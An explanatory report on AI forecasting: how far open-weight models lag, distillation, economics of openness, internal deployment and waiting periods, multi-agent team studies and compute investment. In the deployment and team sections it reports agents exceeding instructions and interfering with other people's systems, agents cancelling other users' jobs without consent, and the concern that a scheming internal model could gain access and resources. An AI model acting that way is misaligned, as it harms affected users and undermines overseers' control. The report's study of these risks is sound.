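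Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (October 2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers. A small organisation could own a private copy that no company can switch off. But running a million copies still takes a data centre, so publishing the weights does little to reduce the advantage of the companies that own most of the chips.

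Spreading advanced AI widely could also be dangerous. If a technology makes attack much easier than defence, the risk increases with the number of people who have it. Open development also encourages developers to build on the same designs, so their systems might all fail in the same way instead of keeping each other in check, as some people hope they would.

### How far behind are the open models?

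In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For a given open model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, then counts the days from the closed model's release to the publication of the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
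|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 4, 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 1, 2026 | 175 |

A model falls one day further behind each day, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3. It was still the best open model, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323. If Moonshot had not released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model would have been at most 177 days behind, so its decision made this level of ability publicly available up to 84 days sooner.

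Raschka used the Progress Index because it keeps the same scale over time. Artificial Analysis also has a better-known Intelligence Index, but its tests change between versions. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 38 on the Intelligence Index in October, when Mistral had announced the model but not yet published its weights. That score can be used to compare Large 4 with other models from the same month, but it can't be converted into days.

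Other methods mostly give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026, which corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

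The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. A forum post with a similar title to Raschka's, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so public tests may understate how far open models lag. All the methods leave out whatever closed developers have built but not released.

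The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger for hacking. Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by comparing GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute treats the gap as advance notice for defenders. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, they can expect that some months later anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability, whichever company publishes it.

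That forecast depends on the gap staying roughly constant. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, and if both the open and closed trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average lag was three months, so on its index the gap has, if anything, widened slightly. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as always catching up because closed models keep mastering more valuable tasks.

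Competition between closed developers, rather than open models, currently determines how much time the leader has for safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, yet they overtake each other within weeks. Bostrom's worry would matter more if these companies agreed to pause. At the present pace, open models would match today's best closed model about three months later, and the companies would then have to decide whether to continue the pause.

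### Learning from a rival's outputs

A developer can keep its weights secret and still teach its rivals. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers, and trains the student to make those answers more likely. If x is a prompt and y is the teacher's answer, training reduces the average of

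−log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the same answer.

Training a student model on a teacher model's answers can be much cheaper than having the student learn from scratch. The teacher may have tried thousands of solutions during reinforcement learning before it found a reliable method, while the student is trained only on answers that use that method. In March 2023, a team at Stanford University spent less than $600 to train the smallest Llama model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. In a small comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as its teacher. Small students usually remain well behind their teachers on harder tasks.

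Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, limiting how much any customer can use it, and forbidding distillation in their terms. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open also covers the model's outputs, and Lambert says this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. Only keeping the model inside the company prevents distillation completely. Distillation is therefore one reason to expect rivals to catch up sooner when a developer sells access to a model than when it uses the model only internally.

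It also complicates the forecast about a pause. If open models stay close mainly by learning from newer closed ones, their developers would slow down as they ran out of better teachers, and the leaders could pause for more than three months before anyone overtook them. If open developers depend mostly on their own research, they would overtake the leaders within three months. The steady lag doesn't settle which is true, because published research and staff moving between companies could also produce it.

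### When does publishing pay?

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) analyses the choice with a model of three companies over two periods. An incumbent developer sets a licence fee and a level of openness, η, for its AI model. A deployer, such as a company that makes a programming assistant, pays the fee and adapts the AI model for its customers. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model at a low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

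Openness includes documentation, tools and legal rights as well as weights. It makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But published tools also make it easier to adapt the entrant's model later. Experience works in the incumbent's favour, because a deployer that has used one model heavily knows how to get good results from it. If Q is how much the deployer used the model in the first period and k is how much it learned from each unit of use, it stays with the incumbent when

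kQ ≥ η.

The incumbent has three strategies. It can *harvest* by being fully open, charging a high fee and accepting that the deployer will leave. It can *defend* by keeping the high fee but limiting openness enough to make the deployer stay. Or it can *dominate* by charging a low fee, so that the deployer gains enough experience to stay even though the model is fairly open.

With one set of example values from the paper, in which the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can't exceed 1.5, the incumbent's profits are:

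| Learning per unit of use (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 |

As experience becomes more valuable, the best level of openness falls and then rises, and the changes are abrupt. At a k of about 0.19, the best level drops from 1.5 to 0.3, although the incumbent's profit hardly changes. A forecaster who knew everything about such a company except the exact value of k could still get its policy badly wrong.

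Forcing developers to be open can backfire. When k is 0.25, a rule requiring full openness would raise openness only from 1.29 to 1.5, but the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer and would charge the high fee instead. The deployer's use of the model would fall by about 39% in the first period and rise by about 9% in the second, when it would benefit from being able to switch more easily. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss to society is larger than the later gain.

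The analysis assumes that the AI models are about equally capable and that nobody worries about misuse, so it covers only part of the decision. Xu and colleagues also warn that one can't infer a real company's strategy from fees, disclosures and customer loyalty alone, since differences in quality or marketing could produce the same pattern.

### Meta and OpenAI

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. Someone leaked them within about a week, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. In July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta kept publishing Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without releasing the weights.

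Xu and colleagues' analysis doesn't fit the Llama years well, because Meta made its money from advertising, not licence fees. Bostrom's point about giving software away to increase the value of something else fits them better. By April 2026 Meta was offering Muse Spark through its own applications and a paid service for developers. This gave it a reason to restrict openness to keep customers, as in the *defend* strategy, though it may have had other reasons too.

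Meta changed course again in October 2026, but only partly. It introduced a more advanced closed model, Muse Wonder, and a few days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the published model as version 1.2, and Lambert notes that version 1.3 was already out. Kitson reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) that Meta's Alexandr Wang explained the policy by citing security and performance. Under the licence, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to use the model in their products.

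OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it published its gpt-oss models under a permissive licence but kept its flagship models closed. In the second period of Xu and colleagues' analysis, both developers choose full openness because they have no later sales to protect. A company likewise has few later sales to protect with an outdated or secondary product, so it can publish that product without giving away what most of its customers pay for.

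This suggests that leading companies will publish their older or smaller models, while companies that are behind will publish their best. That forecast fits OpenAI, Moonshot and Meta in October 2026. It does not fully explain Meta's decision in 2024 to publish Llama 3.1 405B, which was only 71 days behind the best closed model. Whether a company earns money by selling access to its best model may be a better guide than its rank, but this is also imperfect, since Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before it published the weights.

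Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise expects the future of open models to depend more on economics than on their capabilities. Governments could override the economics. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In October, China proposed restrictions on exporting AI technology for generating malicious software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, so a broad version of those restrictions could change the forecast more than any company's strategy.

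### What the bond market did

Financial markets offer a hint about whether investors think openness matters. If people expect either extreme abundance or extinction, they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. A study by Andrews and Farboodi found that yields (annual returns) on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed.

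Björkegren repeated the exercise with 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, comparing bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all releases, the change was roughly zero. The model's quality, its distance from the best model and whether it was Chinese made no clear difference.

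Björkegren allows many explanations. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to make firms borrow more to build their own systems. They may think open models make an extremely good or extremely bad future more likely. Or the release dates may have coincided with unrelated market movements, which is hard to dismiss because the windows overlap so much. The 47 windows of 31 trading days add up to nearly 1,500 days, about twice as many as the whole period contained, so the average day fell in about two windows. Björkegren's regressions allow for the overlap, but the windows still provide less independent data than 47 separate ones would. The difference between open and closed releases is better established than the rise around open ones, which some of his tests could not distinguish from the general trend.

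### Publishing with safeguards

A company that sells access to a model can block dangerous requests, ban users and fix mistakes, but once it has published the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that users can train a published model to ignore its safeguards at little cost, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt the model. Licences are also hard to enforce. For example, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

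Developers can therefore try to make the model itself less dangerous. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, which Lambert thinks lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks. If this works, the model lacks some of the skill needed for cyberattacks, so users can't bring it out with clever prompts.

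Moonshot tested how the cuts affected the model's ability to exploit real software flaws. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. Finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, and Moonshot wanted its model to be good at programming.

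Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limits of hacking ability. By its own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7% on this test, so K3.1 Pro gave attackers nothing that did better on it than what they could already download. That standard is weak if only some developers follow it, because one careless release raises the level that the others consider acceptable. Özcan and colleagues propose instead that developers publish a model only after showing that it is safe enough, and limit access to models that don't pass.

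AISI's tests suggest that K3.1 Pro kept a great deal of ability after the cuts. On three simulated computer networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, although neither model completed the hardest network. This puts K3.1 Pro about five months behind, within the range AISI had estimated before Moonshot made the cuts.

The cuts also provide less protection if they are easy to reverse. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train K3.1 Pro on hacking material and see how quickly its score returns to 90.5%. If a few days of training restore the score, the cuts will stop only casual attackers. If it takes months, closed models will probably have advanced by then, and defenders will have had longer to fix the flaws.

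## Where AI systems are put to work and who gets them first

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret still has to decide whether to use the model only inside the company or also offer it to outsiders, either to everyone or to a chosen few. Whoever runs the model can give a whole job to one system or divide it among many agents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions and tools.

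When developers use AI systems internally, they speed up research that outsiders can't see. How widely they share access to a model affects who discovers its flaws and who gains from its abilities. Dividing work among agents can cause failures that tests of a single agent miss.

### Models that help build their successors

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why a company might keep its best model to itself. AI researchers are its scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company than the income from selling access to it. Keeping the model off the market also keeps it from rivals. The company Safe Superintelligence plans to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, which implies that the public will never get its earlier models.

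A model used in this way writes code, prepares data and runs experiments for its successor. The successor arrives sooner and is better at the same work. In an invented example, each generation would take people working alone six months to develop. Generation A makes research 1.5 times as fast as people working alone, B makes it twice as fast and C three times. The company therefore finishes B four months after A, C three months after B, and D two months after C. If it releases each generation six months after finishing it, the public still has A when the company starts using D, nine months after finishing A. If it released each generation after one month, the public would have C by then.

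The loop in which AI speeds up AI research has already begun. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. At double speed, six months of private use puts a company about a year ahead of the public, measured at the old pace. Anthropic warned about the loop in a June 2026 report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes that report as arguably more important than the government's order that month restricting Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

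### How long models stay inside

Outsiders know little about how long companies use their models before releasing them. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release and finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, more than a year before making it available. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases are all several years old, and they don't establish a typical gap because they are only the ones that companies or journalists happened to reveal. Gemini 4 Argon's public release came two weeks after its limited release, but that gap doesn't include the time Google's own staff had already been using it.

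The latest reports give more detail on the size of the capability gap between unreleased and public models than on how long it lasts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some colleagues wanted to keep future models inside permanently. These sources are anonymous, but there is also public evidence of the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Most people couldn't try that model and learned what it could do from the proof.

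When a model is public, users complain about its mistakes, researchers test it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, and that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed or proposed laws and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover internal use. But a regulator can't do much with a broad definition if it doesn't know which models a company is using internally. The American review framework of June 2026 also counts back from a release date, which a model that is only ever used internally would never have.

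Internal models may also have weaker safeguards. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, even harmful ones. An internal model may need to read the company's secret code, change it and run large experiments, and each permission makes it more useful and harder to oversee. Stix and colleagues worry most that a model secretly pursuing its own goals (a "scheming" model) could gain access and resources while it works on its successors. They admitted in 2025 that much of this was speculation, because companies disclosed so little. Mills reports that unreleased models have since caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, and quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

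### What a wait can achieve

When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026, it also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Constantin reports that the company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Amodei has proposed a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer and let a government agency extend it.

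In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the 14-day waits. Even then, the total delay is only 6 × 14 = 84 days.

In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If that model makes research a times as fast as people alone, and the new one would make it b times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next generation by

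w(1 − a/b) days.

A 14-day wait delays research by seven days if the new model would double the speed of research, but by little more than one day if it would add only a tenth. Six generations that each doubled the speed would reduce Häggström's 84 days to 42, close to the 37 days that Gould and Bostock got from a much more detailed model. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

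Lifland also estimates the delays to two earlier milestones. Keeping to a 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The longer estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do.

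A wait that barely changes the date can still be useful if somebody tests the model in the meantime. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests but probably not for slow laboratory studies. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment each time a company starts using a new frontier model internally, which would give the wait a definite purpose. Lifland also sees a short wait as useful practice, since a company that has never held back a model for two weeks is unlikely to manage three months smoothly.

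Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which has delayed some launches. The pause should reduce misuse, but it leaves the public less informed. If the company holds a model back from research for 14 days and from release for six months, it can still use the model for research for about five and a half months before the public sees it.

### Everyone or a few

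Gradual public release lets society find a model's flaws while they are still fairly harmless. If a flaw appears once in a million conversations, selected testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, while the public would see it about ten times in ten million. But the same arithmetic applies to misuse. If one person in a million would use the model for a serious attack, a thousand vetted customers will probably include no such person, while a hundred million users will include about a hundred. Wide release is therefore a good way to learn about mistakes that people can correct, but not to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

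Developers often try to get some of both benefits. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172* that the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave the public a model in the same class as Anthropic's Mythos, with strong safeguards. A developer can also give a model that is good at hacking to defenders first, though the defenders may need more than a few weeks. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and a hospital would have far fewer engineers for such work.

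Restricting the release of an AI system gives an advantage to those who get access. Stix and colleagues quote a comparison with wartime codebreakers, whose ability changed outcomes because few people had it. A bank or an army with early access could gain in the same way, and its competitors might not know why they were losing.

Some people Mills spoke to favour keeping the best models inside the companies and selling products based on them, for example in science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits without general access to the models. But the developer would choose which fields benefited, and outsiders would learn little about what else the models could do. A forecaster should expect wide release to lead to many small, well-publicised failures, and restricted release to lead to fewer reports, the first of which may concern something serious.

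### Which uses come first

Developers also affect the order in which AI changes different parts of life. Forethought describes three paths. It calls the one that starts with AI research a "silent intelligence explosion" and considers it unusually dangerous. The most useful preparations for that path would be ways to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown.

If agents spread through the economy first, AI will be a major political issue by the time AGI arrives, and different people may be in power. Preparing for that means working out technical and legal rules for agents of roughly human ability. If AI first improves how people find information and make decisions, they may be able to coordinate on a scale that is impossible today, so it would be a mistake to build plans around the decision-making processes of the 2020s.

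A company that reserves its best models for research makes the silent path more likely, while one that sells agents to employers helps bring change to the wider economy. Employers, regulators and the difficulty of each application also affect the outcome. Forethought argued in December 2025 that the silent path got too much attention, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and existing systems already seemed close to causing other big changes.

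The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly match either path. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would write over 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of the year, which would be a large change outside the AI companies. At the same time, the companies' strongest models were speeding up AI research in private. Forethought's advice for the two paths may therefore apply at once, leaving less time for each set of preparations than a forecaster who expected only one path would assume.

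### Teams in which nobody owns the problem

Developers usually test how a model behaves on its own, but customers can use it in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a manager split a programming job into eight parts, one for each programmer.

In one job, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough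 cases and staying within budget.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On another job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on a different job predicts how much less safely it will act in a team.

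Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. Much of this gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers on a team kept to their own parts, so teams were less likely to test the whole program and discover that it sent sick patients home, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. After controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap was 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

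That figure may be biased because the recording of behaviours from the transcripts was done by another Claude model, which knew how each run had ended. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but knowing the outcome could still have influenced it. The explanation also worked less well for the news job, where only Opus 4.7 showed the pattern consistently.

Changing the teams gave more direct evidence. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the sepsis score by 26 points. Having the manager write down the safety requirements raised it by 15, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they didn't test the program any more often. Both measures together added 32 points, which more than closed the gap. Group chats and code reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety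 problems. A similar ethics lead improved consulting proposals by teams of Opus 4.1 agents. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other developers' models might fail differently.

### One agent per person

The agents in those teams were all supposed to want the same thing. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each worked for a different user, in 77 simulated scenarios where the users had to share something scarce. They compared these agents, which could send each other messages, with a single agent that served everybody. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were:

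| What the users shared | Measure of success | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research jobs | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing code changes before a deadline | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

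In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed for different reasons in each task. With the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that paid had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it paid before the request arrived. At the clinic, Opus 5 often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

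The remedies differed too. A team lead improved the use of the computing budget at every team size. In the group orders, letting only a lead pay made almost no difference. But blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, compared with 46% when the team tried again without changes. At the clinic, better instructions raised success from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the shared agent. Separate agents can therefore do at least as well as a shared one if somebody knows which rule is missing.

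The choice of model also mattered. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group can do well even when some members treat others badly. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against people's. This weakens the comparison because Claude models did best in it.

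A shared agent is often not available. For example, when customers of different companies send their agents to the same booking site, nobody can appoint a coordinator. Where a shared agent does exist, its operator sees everyone's requests and decides whose come first.

### Predicting failures but not incidents

During 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions and interfered with other people's systems. Paliskara and colleagues note that this happened even though the agents shared a goal. The cases are consistent with the view that an agent's setting affects its behaviour, but they have no comparison group, so they can't show what the same model would have done alone or with fewer permissions. The experiments can, because they change the setting and keep the model the same.

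Someone who knows how a company uses its agents can predict the likely kinds of failure. If nobody is responsible for the whole system, no one will deal with problems that fall outside every agent's task. If each agent serves a different user, some will act on old information or help their own user by harming another. If a company gives a powerful unreleased model wide permissions, outsiders may first learn of the model from an accident.

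It is much harder to predict when a particular incident will happen and whom it will harm. Suppose one run in a million ends in a serious breach, and a company's agents do 100,000 independent runs a day. The chance of at least one breach is 95% over 30 days but about 10% on any given day, and the victim depends on which weakness an agent finds. If better supervision reduced the rate to one in ten million, the 30-day chance would fall to 26%. The date and the victim would still be just as hard to predict.

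## How investment sets the pace

A developer can't train a model or run a thousand agents until somebody has paid for the chips. Investors who expect profits give money to developers, who spend it on computing power and staff to produce more capable models. Those models bring in revenue and raise investors' expectations, which leads to more investment. The pace of an AI transition therefore depends partly on how long investors keep paying.

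### Once around the loop

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, but the company lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Investors kept funding it because they expected large profits later, and they had some reason to expect them. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* estimated that the GPT-4 models had earned about 34 times what they cost to train, although that estimate excludes the cost of running the models for customers.

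Better models don't always bring in more money. In October 2026, OpenAI reportedly expected its annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese article from 虎嗅网, reports that by the end of November the figure had stayed near $50 billion for two months. People close to the company partly blamed GPT-6.2, which did well on tests but which one early user found almost unusable for complicated jobs. The model can't be the whole explanation, because revenue had already been flat for more than a month when OpenAI released it on November 17.

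Investors began to doubt OpenAI's growth. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. But customers were still spending heavily on AI elsewhere. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier and 1.7 times OpenAI's.

A developer also has to release a better model before customers will pay for it. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the Epoch index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Until its release, the internal model can speed up Anthropic's research but earns nothing from customers.

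### Building takes longer than raising money

Investors can change their minds in a week, but a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build. A chip factory takes several years, and new power stations and power lines can take longer still. Most of the computing power developers will have in 2027 therefore comes from decisions they and their suppliers have already made.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, with 80 more due next year and 100 the year after, and anything it orders now will take three years to arrive. If builders finish the work in progress, it will have 180 units after one year and 280 after two, whether or not its investors leave tomorrow. Their leaving would affect its capacity only from the third year. Real projects are less certain, since a builder who stops getting paid can abandon a half-finished data centre, but capacity two years ahead is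 still much easier to forecast than capacity five years ahead.

Anthropic pays more to get computing power sooner. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that computing bought under short-term deals costs the company significantly more than computing under multi-year contracts. Anthropic is preparing its own infrastructure to replace the short-term computing, but has to keep paying the higher price until that infrastructure is ready.

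The delays can also leave the industry with too many chips, because companies must guess demand years ahead. In early December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared under a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Rates can fall within months, but the data centres companies ordered when rates were high keep opening for years.

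### Adding up chips and algorithms

Forecasters often track effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If C is the computing power used in training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, then effective compute is

E = C × A, and so ln E = ln C + ln A.

The logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a forecaster can divide the growth between the two factors. If C grows fourfold in a year and A grows sixfold, E grows 24-fold, and computing power accounts for ln 4 / ln 24, or about 44%, of the growth.

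The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025). Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows 30-fold a year, with computing power accounting for 47% of the growth. Recent growth may have been much slower. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They were very uncertain, because companies disclose so little about their training runs, but if they are right, the annual growth factor for computing power in 2025 was closer to one than to five.

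| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold | 44% |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | 28% |
| None | 6-fold | 6-fold | 0% |
| None | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 0% |

The bottom two rows show what could happen if spending stopped growing. Computing power would keep growing for a while, because a developer that spends the same amount every year still adds chips. If it has 100 units and buys 100 more each year, its computing power doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third. After several years the developer would be approaching the fourth row, where effective compute still grows sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 56% of the pace in the second row.

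But the fourth row is too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. They have to run experiments to learn which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose researchers need four times as much computing power next year to improve efficiency sixfold again. If their supply doesn't grow, they will have a quarter of what they need, and progress will run at 0.25^0.45, or about 54%, of its former speed. Efficiency then grows only 2.6-fold, as in the bottom row, and the shortage gets worse every year. By the same formula, a developer could make up for the first year's shortage with about three times as much research labour. AI systems could do some of this work,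 but they also need chips to run on.

Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's estimate that AI itself caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips separately reduces AI's share to under 50%. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research computing would slow AI progress more than METR's figure implies.

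The two factors also overlap because many new algorithms help more in larger training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In one of Davidson's invented examples, a design called mixture of experts improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and by four times in one 100,000 times larger. Part of the sixfold gain may therefore exist only because training runs grew. If a factor of 1.5 out of the six depended on larger runs, computing power would account for ln 6 / ln 24, or 56%, of the growth instead of 44%. Davidson guesses that the problem is small in practice if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, since computing power changes less over such short periods. Davidson also wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

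### Kaplan's account of compute

Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of recent growth in what models can do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that many had taken far fewer and that outsiders usually overestimate the number.

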